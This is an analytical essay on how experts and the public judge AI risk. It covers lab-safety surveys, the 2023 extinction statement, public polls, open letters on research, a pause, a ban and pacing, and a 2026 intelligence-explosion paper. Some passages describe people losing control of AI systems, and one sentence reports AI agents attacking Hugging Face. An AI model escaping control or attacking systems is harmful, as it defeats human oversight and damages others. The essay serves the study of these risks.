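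The two questions also produced different rankings. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. A government using this panel to decide where to start would therefore have somewhat different priorities depending on which ranking it used. Weapons and cyberattacks were near the top of both, which is probably the study's best evidence for putting any particular risk first.

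The panel agreed more on who should deal with the risks. For nearly all of them, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and the ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies were similar.

### Fifty practices and almost no dissent

In June 2023, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported what experts thought AI companies should do. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) responded. They rated how strongly they agreed that "AGI labs" should adopt each of up to 50 practices. The term meant companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

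A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. On average, 85.2% agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. 98% of respondents agreed with each of seven practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits of models. Only 16.2% disagreed with the most contested practice, a rule against releasing models much more capable than any existing ones.

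Non-response matters less here than in the larger surveys. A practice supported by 50 of the 51 respondents would have the support of 54% of the 92 people invited, even if all 41 non-respondents opposed it. On the same assumption, support for the average practice would fall just short of a majority, but it is very unlikely that all 41 would object to nearly every practice.

Who was invited matters much more. The team selected people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and also considered whether they were available and willing to take part. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked for organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. People who have made a career of AI safety are likely to favour safety practices. If the team had invited 92 AI researchers who think the danger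 is exaggerated, it might have found far less support.

Still, near-unanimity among invited specialists has some value. Respondents from the labs agreed with these practices more strongly on average than academics did (1.54 against 1.16, on a scale from −2 to 2), even though companies often resist outside scrutiny. A company that refused to test its models for dangerous capabilities could not easily claim that specialists were divided on the matter, or that only outsiders wanted such tests. The survey can't establish that the tests work, or that AI researchers in general would support them.

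The wording also made agreement easier. Respondents endorsed "appropriate" safety restrictions and a pause in development if a lab found "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Two people can agree with the second statement and still disagree about whether a particular capability is dangerous enough to require a pause. Support was lower for some of the more specific obligations. The ten lowest-rated practices included registering large training runs with a government, notifying a government before releasing a model, and notifying other labs, though even these had more support than opposition.

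More importantly, respondents never had to choose between practices. They could agree with all 50, and the statements did not mention what any of them would cost. Schuett and colleagues also received suggestions for another 50 practices, as one would expect when respondents could add a practice without giving up another. A regulator with the staff to enforce only five practices could start with the five that had the highest average ratings, but respondents might have picked a different five if asked.

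### Acceptable risk before general AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people to accompany a report on the future of AI research, which The Decoder describes as the work of 24 experienced researchers. According to van der Weij's summary of the report on the forum LessWrong, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Asked to choose, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and 23% preferred the reverse.

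This comes closer to showing a priority than most of the survey results, because respondents had to put one aim above another. But concern about risk may not be the only reason 77% chose as they did. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who considers AGI distant or mostly hype has a reason to prefer the other option even if she isn't worried about safety. Each respondent could also decide how much risk was "acceptable", so the result doesn't show how cautious the 77% want developers to be.

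The survey also asked about halting AGI research until there are ways to control such systems fully. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a smaller but notable share of respondents wanted a halt, while the majority either did not support one or thought it would be unenforceable. Those who thought it unenforceable might still support a halt that could be enforced. Most respondents therefore put acceptable risk ahead of AGI without backing a halt, much as many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys want more safety research but not slower progress. Researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 leaned more towards slowing down, but only 103 took part.

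## The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of 2023

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 AI researchers, engineers and executives publicly signed a single sentence written by the Center for AI Safety. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed this "alongside" other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that some of the field's most accomplished people take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how many of their colleagues do. The sentence is also loose enough that one signatory wrote two days later that he did not think AI posed any risk of extinction.

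### What each phrase commits a signatory to

"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, so anyone who signs the statement must think that people can reduce the risk at least a little. They may favour any way of doing so, from university research to a worldwide ban.

"The risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists but sets no minimum probability, so someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, which also includes a permanent and severe loss of human control.

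The words "from AI" don't specify what would cause the risk. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took them to imply an AI system acting on its own in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a critical essay published the same day. They objected that people who use AI recklessly or maliciously are likely to cause the same harms much sooner. But signatories may have had such people in mind too. Yoshua Bengio, the second name on the list, had recently described four ways an AI might come to pursue goals that clash with humanity's interests. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the main one was a malicious person telling it to do something bad.

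"A global priority" can be one of many, so a signatory need not rank AI risk above anything else. Lazar and colleagues define the phrase more strictly: global priorities are the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. By that definition, someone who signed the statement made a much stronger claim than someone who answered "more" in the AI Impacts surveys.

"Alongside" is the most ambiguous word in the statement. It can mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, or that it deserves as much effort. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged the second, stronger reading with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for as much effort as the world had put into nuclear risks. The signatories had not endorsed the headline or Hendrycks's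 call.

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explained why he signed a warning about extinction without believing in that danger. He had focused on the statement's comparison of AI with other risks, and thought that society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to that word. In *AI #14*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the same sentence to mean that AI poses an extinction risk, and was delighted that news outlets had focused on that. Mowshowitz's reading fits the wording better. But a count of the signatures includes Schneier's, and nobody knows how many other signatories read the sentence as he did.

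The sentence contains no probability, date or proposed action, and does not name anyone who should act. People with very different views could therefore sign it, such as a professor who puts the risk at no more than 1% over the next two centuries and hopes signing will bring a few more research grants, or a campaigner who expects extinction within ten years and wants governments to close data centres. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, called the statement "a tent large enough to include me" and said he had signed because it sounds true on either kind of view.

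### Why the Center wrote only one sentence

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter to draw broader agreement. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. He also warned that with a longer text, "people might object to small details", as Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

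Each claim added to a letter can reduce the number of people willing to sign it. If a letter makes ten claims and each independently puts off one sympathetic reader in ten, only about 35% of sympathetic readers (0.9¹⁰) would accept all ten and sign. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had criticised an open letter calling for a six-month pause because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He signed the Center's sentence, which doesn't mention a pause.

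The Center therefore got more signatures by limiting what signatories had to agree to. Hendrycks hoped the statement would lead others to think about policies that could reduce the risk, but a government could not have learned from it which policies to adopt.

In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern. This purpose did not require a policy. A view becomes common knowledge when people hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Researchers who each think they are the only one worried may all keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Hendrycks told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that some industry leaders had voiced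 their fears only in private.

For this purpose, the full list of signatories matters more than the famous names. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement on the forum LessWrong, complained that the Center had added no new signatures since at least a day before the release. The commenter was glad that Geoffrey Hinton had signed, but thought many academics would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own institution.

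### Who signed

Hinton and Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all heads of leading AI companies, signed the statement. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and professors at Chinese universities. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety also mentioned philosophers, lawyers, economists, physicists, and scientists who study pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology among the signatories.

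The Center for AI Safety later published a longer list of signatories, which includes Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and the musician Grimes. As a former nuclear regulator, Macfarlane knows a good deal about how governments deal with rare disasters, so her view on what deserves priority is worth having, but she has no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape human control.

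The Center sorted the names into "AI Scientists", including Hassabis and Amodei, and "Other Notable Figures", including Altman. People could tick a box on the public sign-up form to say they were AI scientists. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which can verify identity more easily than expertise in AI. Undark, a science magazine, noted that hundreds of signatories had described themselves as AI scientists. That number is not a reliable count of experts, though nobody doubts the expertise of the researchers at the top of the list.

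The Center's longer list of signatories includes a research scientist at Meta AI. Meyer wrote that no one from Meta had signed and attributed this to the press release, but the press release said only that Meta's leaders had not.

### Signatures without a denominator

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known AI experts, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed. There is no public record of how many people saw it and declined, so the 350 signatories could have been most of those approached or a small minority. Time's article *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number at more than 500, but the list could have grown because more people heard of it, even if nobody changed their mind.

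The share of AI researchers who signed the statement is a very poor estimate of support for it, because someone may not sign for many reasons besides disagreement. She may never have seen the statement, her employer may discourage public positions, or she may dislike group statements, as Schneier says he should have learned to. Even if all 350 original signatories had been among the about 18,500 AI researchers AI Impacts could reach by email that autumn, they would have made up less than 2% of the group. Yet roughly 40% of those who answered the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even allowing for non-response bias, many researchers who never signed must take the risk seriously.

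The opposite mistake is to treat the signatories' fame as a substitute for the missing number. An organiser who approached only eminent sceptics could probably collect an impressive list too, and the signatures on both lists could be genuine.

Signatures can refute the claim that no serious researcher believes AI could cause extinction, because one serious researcher who believes it is enough to prove the claim wrong. Hinton and Bengio are good examples because they have also explained their fears elsewhere, so readers don't have to infer their views from one sentence. Hinton had left Google the same month the statement was released so that he could speak more freely. An anonymous survey cannot provide this kind of evidence, since readers don't know who answered and cannot ask them what they meant.

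Prominent dissenters also show that experts are not unanimous. In a public debate with Bengio about AI and extinction, LeCun agreed that human-level AI was coming but said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." His confidence depends on developers recognising the danger in time and all choosing to stop. Andrew Ng, another leading computer scientist, rejected the statement in a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, though he wrote that he really respected some of the scientists who had signed it. Lajoie and Sridhar, two core members of Bengio's own institute in Montreal, Mila, argued against making extinction from AI a global priority in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

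### Do company leaders gain from the warning?

Lazar and colleagues distrust the executives who signed the statement. In their view, the greatest danger from a technology usually comes from people who use it to gain wealth and power, and the leaders of AI companies are in the best position to do that. They also argue that the regulations these leaders have proposed would strengthen their own position. Altman, for example, supported government licences for the makers of the largest models, which a company worth billions can obtain more easily than a start-up can.

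Meyer suspected that the lack of detail appealed to executives because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on what they did next. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023), the linguist Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem.

According to Hendrycks, the executives were finally saying in public what they had long said in private. Both explanations could be true, since a person can sincerely fear something and also profit from saying so. Altman's record is inconclusive. He asked the US Senate for regulation, but also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly took back the threat.

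A better reply is to disregard the executives' signatures. Those of Hinton, Bengio, Russell and many other academics would remain, and they would still refute the claim that no serious researcher fears extinction. Some academics also benefit from attention to AI risk, through grants and prestige, but they have much less to gain from licensing rules. The objection is a good reason to examine the policies that company leaders propose, but a weaker reason to reject the statement, which contains no policy proposals.

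### Does it draw attention away from present harms?

Bender, Meyer, and Lazar and colleagues worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. In its press release, the Center called addressing those harms "crucial", and Hendrycks argued that societies can manage several risks at once. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner whose own cause could compete with AI risk for public attention, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

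Hendrycks is right that societies can work on more than one problem, but individual people often can't. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeats the case for putting nearer harms first and adds that researchers have limited resources. When a laboratory hires someone to study loss of control, it can't use that position for research on bias.

Extinction did not displace other worries, at least among researchers. In the University College London survey, more than a year after the statement, only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk as the greatest worry. However, the survey did not cover legislators or journalists, and the critics worried about those groups' attention at least as much as about researchers' attention.

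### Is extinction an urgent priority at all?

Lazar and colleagues objected most strongly to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2023 the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change, which the sentence does not mention, had very likely begun. They believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, harms already happening should come first. They also argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

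This dilemma leaves out a middle position. Someone may think the danger is ten years away and that preparing for it will also take ten years, in which case the work has to start now. Hendrycks made a similar point in saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". Lazar and colleagues could answer that it is hard to prepare when nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. But they also want institutions that could respond to new risks as people learn more, and they accept precautions against risks that have not yet materialised.

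The two sides therefore disagree less in practice than the argument over the sentence suggests. Lazar and colleagues think extreme risks should be part of the conversation but not dominate it. Schneier quoted their call to give more weight to urgent risks and agreed with it, although he had signed the statement they were criticising. He could do both because he took "a global priority" to be a more modest claim than they did.

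### What people said when pollsters asked them

Several polls have put the sentence to people who had not chosen to sign it.

| People asked | Date | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Adults in nine countries | October 2023 | about 1,100 per country | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
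| Audience at a Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The 70% comes from *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. YouGov conducted the poll online for the institute, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The institute's press release is not entirely reliable, since it gives the share who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another.

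Seven weeks earlier, in June, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, had found that 59% of American adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between the polls, but the answer options might. Among those who took a side in the June poll, 69% agreed, so the two polls may reflect much the same opinion if YouGov gave people less opportunity to stay neutral.

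The June poll also shows that agreement with the statement may mean little. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Given the share who agreed with the statement, at least 27% must have agreed while worrying little. The most common estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, though the median was 15%. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may still oppose specific policies to carry it out.

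Support looks weaker outside the United States, mainly because more people did not take a side. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), a nine-country survey published by the British government, no more than 13% disagreed with the statement in any country. Even in Germany, at least three-quarters of those who took a side agreed. Public First's *AI Safety* reports a similar pattern in Britain, where 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. However, the Centre's summary of its survey quotes the statement without the words "from AI". If the questionnaire also omitted them, some respondents may have been thinking of extinction from any cause.

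The Harvard undergraduates were less convinced than Americans in general, perhaps partly because of their age. Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among 18- to 24-year-olds, although it estimated that a majority of them still agreed. The wording of the Harvard question is also uncertain. The abstract of *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024) describes students as agreeing that extinction risk deserves "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war, which is a stronger claim than the original statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the 2026 paper that compares the polls, treats the wording as identical. It also gives the number of students as 273, while the abstract gives 326. The smaller number may count only those who answered this question.

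The 2026 event provides the least evidence about the views of people who did not attend. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also co-wrote the paper on the audience's views, which covers the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Since 93% agreed with the sentence before he spoke, agreement had little room to rise, and the increase to 96% amounts to about three people. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%, though people who have just heard a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

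Growing concern as AI has advanced might partly explain the gap between this audience and the earlier polls, as the paper suggests, but people who attend an evening talk with such a title probably already differ from the public. The comparison with the Harvard students is also weak evidence of a change since 2024, because only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

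## Open letters that ask for research, a pause, a ban or a slower pace

Four open letters asked for specific actions, unlike the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised three of them and let anyone sign. The fourth and most recent was for employees of AI companies.

| Letter | Demand | Early count | Later count |
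|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | over 70 | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | hundreds | 31,810 |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | over 15,000 | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | International tools for slowing AI development if necessary | 1,134 | 1,324 |

The number of signatures on an open letter is a poor measure of support because it depends heavily on publicity and on whom the organisers approached. The call for a ban on superintelligence has about twelve times as many signatures as the call for research on making AI beneficial, but that doesn't show that a ban is twelve times as popular. The wording of the demands and the names of the signatories are more informative than the counts.

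### 2015: more research

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", in fields ranging from computer security to economics, law and philosophy. The institute published it days after its early January conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The letter refers to "potential pitfalls" but not to catastrophe, and it doesn't say how much research is enough or who should pay for it.

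*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's page gives the later total as 11,251 in one place and "over 8,000" in another, probably because nobody updated the text.

The early signatories matter more than the total number. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, although LeCun now rejects Hinton and Bengio's fears of extinction. The head of the chip maker Nvidia also signed, as did Hassabis, Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys.

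Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that on 15 January Elon Musk, another signatory, announced a $10 million gift for research grants that the Institute would administer. One rich person could therefore meet part of the demand for research within a week, whereas a pause needs every leading company to take part.

### 2023: a pause of at least six months

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, and not to resume for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

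The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", so its demand was less precise than it looked. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold of computation, but did not specify one.

Signing the letter also meant endorsing much more than a pause. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, job losses and the possibility that "nonhuman minds" would replace people. It called for new regulators, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. A researcher who had signed the 2015 letter could support the research funding but reject several of the other proposals.

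Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations concerned with AI. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. By 31 March the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It acknowledged that some had hedged their support and said that not all of them agreed with the letter "a hundred percent".

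Some of the names on the letter were false because it reached social media before its planned release, and people maliciously added others to the list before the Future of Life Institute was ready. The Institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top. For at least one of its letters, it says it confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the list. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or the person has announced the signature in public. These checks can show that a signatory exists, but not whether that person knows anything about AI.

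No leading company paused. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) instead cited new attention from lawmakers in Europe and the United States. The letter may have contributed to this, but the Institute was assessing its own campaign, and ChatGPT's popularity would probably have drawn lawmakers' attention anyway.

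### 2025: a ban until scientists agree

The much shorter October 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was strong public support for going ahead and a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". One scientist who signed the statement stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

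Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The coalition's breadth is politically interesting, but most of these people have no expertise in AI. The Future of Life Institute had more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, the forum user plex (2025) noted that people could also sign through Eko, a campaigning site, and guessed that those signatures counted towards the total after a lighter check.

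The statement does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. A survey could measure agreement, but someone would first have to decide whose answers count and how many must agree. Under the strict definition of consensus that Saeri and colleagues used in their Delphi study, a little over a tenth of the experts could keep the ban in place. If "broad" means what it did in the AI Impacts abstract, agreement among seven in ten would be enough to lift it.

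Governments could appoint a panel instead, as they did for the International AI Safety Report. But a government that wanted the ban lifted could choose people likely to agree. The scientists who knew most about a proposed system would probably work for the company that wanted to build it, and excluding them would leave the decision to people who knew less.

The scientists would also have to make a prediction, since the condition is that development "will be" safe. They could test weaker systems but not the banned one. If they disagreed about how well the test results would apply to it, more testing might not resolve this.

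The condition is not met today under any reasonable definition of a consensus on safety, because too many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys saw a serious chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. But its vagueness makes the statement easier to sign. Someone who expects scientists to agree within five years and someone who expects them never to agree can both support it, although the second person is in effect asking for a permanent ban.

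The companies carried on, and a year later they were openly trying to automate AI research, which many people regard as a route to superintelligence.

### 2026: the option to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

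Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the public list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Of these 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison, a software developer and blogger, later gave the total as 1,324. Readers cannot check the anonymous entries, but the organisers seem to have known who some of the unnamed people were, since one OpenAI employee said he signed with his real name and they preferred to print his online nickname.

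The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a long post in support, argues that so many senior people could sign because of this, because the letter used the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and because it did not spell out the worst dangers. Nate Soares, the pessimist whose Harvard talk the previous section described, complained that "address emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and right.

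Comments from the signatories confirm that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a careful plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation now. Only 70 people left public comments, so we can't tell how common each view was.

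OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The next day, Sam Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The employees' request had still not been met in September, when AI researchers were urging governments to prepare tools for verifying an agreement on pace.

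### Does support narrow as the demand becomes specific?

This cannot be determined from the number of signatures. The count for the 2025 statement grew almost ninefold after the first day, although the wording stayed the same. The Institute had also become better known since 2015, and its newsletter now has more than 70,000 subscribers, who are likely to hear of any letter it launches.

Altman is the clearest example of someone who agreed that reducing AI risk should be a priority but rejected a specific demand. He signed the one-sentence statement but not the pause letter, which he had criticised for its lack of technical nuance. Amodei and Hassabis also signed the statement, and neither signed the pause letter or the call for a prohibition.

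Yudkowsky signed the one-sentence statement but not the pause letter because, as he explained in an essay for Time, he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. A specific demand can lose signatures from people who want more as well as from people who want less, so a refusal to sign doesn't necessarily indicate opposition to slowing down.

Hinton's record fits the theory less well. He did not sign the pause letter, but he signed the one-sentence statement two months later and the much more drastic call for a ban in 2025. He still worked at Google in March 2023, and that may have been a bigger reason not to sign the pause letter than what it demanded.

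These are only a few famous people, and circumstances changed between the letters. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He may have signed because of new evidence of danger, because the demand was milder, or both.

The AI Impacts survey is a better test because its questions about research and pace went to researchers from the same sample in the same month. In 2023, about twice as many wanted more safety research as wanted slower progress. However, some researchers may have opposed a slowdown because they expected it to do harm.

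People seem to be deterred more by what a demand would make them give up than by how specific it is. "Pacing the Frontier" is more specific than the one-sentence statement, because it names a government and gives it a task. Yet company leaders who had not signed the pause letter signed this one, which did not require their companies to give up anything for now. If the US government built the tools and proposed to use them, some of these signatories would probably object.

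### What employees' signatures are worth

Employees of AI companies have first-hand knowledge that outsiders lack. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he wrote his own code, but that he now gives Claude, the company's AI model, high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team there, wrote that such teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Employees' knowledge is less helpful for judging whether an international agreement would work.

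A signature is also stronger evidence of concern when signing is risky for the signer. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI risk. The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. Swante Scholz of Google took a similar risk in 2026 when he wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a dangerous race.

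Most of the July signatories probably risked less by signing. Amodei had signed the letter and OpenAI had endorsed it, so few people at Anthropic or OpenAI would have feared for their jobs. Still, almost a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous. Some may have worried about how their employers would react, and others may not have wanted strangers to find their names.

Mowshowitz also quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The Google figure is probably too high because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The high share at Anthropic may reflect the example of its founders, but the company's reputation for concern about safety also attracts people who already worry about AI. More people there may also have received the letter. Signatures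 from colleagues who sign together should not be counted as independent judgments.

Companies' interests may also have influenced the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. A company near the front could gain from rules that slow everyone equally, because its rivals would find it harder to catch up. Government backing might also protect companies from the antitrust problems that Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned in his comment. O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, rejects such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He signed because he agreed with the text, and he believes that everyone he knows on the list is sincere.

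He is probably right about them, and several of the comments are hard to explain as lobbying. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted and said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. But employees can be sincere while their employers have other reasons for endorsing the same words. The letter contains no rules, so those reasons might show only in the rules the companies propose later.

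### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Two months after the letter, 22 authors set out the case for concern at much greater length in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites it as a working paper of two research centres, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy.

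They say that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Better systems would then act as a larger and faster workforce that builds still better systems. If this led to explosive progress, society would have less time to adapt, people might lose control of the systems, and whoever controlled them might escape the usual checks on power. They conclude that preparing for this "should be an urgent priority".

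Whether the loop would speed up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, but automated researchers also become more numerous or more capable. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and fades if r is below 1.

In their simplest model, software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r is λ divided by β. Published estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months,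 and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is fragile. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, where there would be no explosion. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also omits limits on computing power and data. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed and say they need more data.

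They do not give a shared estimate of how likely an explosion is, and they do not ask for a pause. Most of their proposals are things that policymakers "should consider", such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated research, outside evaluation of systems before companies use them internally, and ways to verify compliance with an agreement on pace. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

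A co-author takes responsibility for more than a signatory does, because the paper contains an argument that others can check. The paper is therefore better evidence of what these 22 people think than their names under a short letter would be, but it is little evidence of how many others agree. At least four of the 22, including Pachocki and Clark, had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", and another works at Guidelight, which helped organise it.

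The paper also says that, to estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their research budgets between human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Much of this information exists only inside the companies, and some of their scientists helped write the paper.

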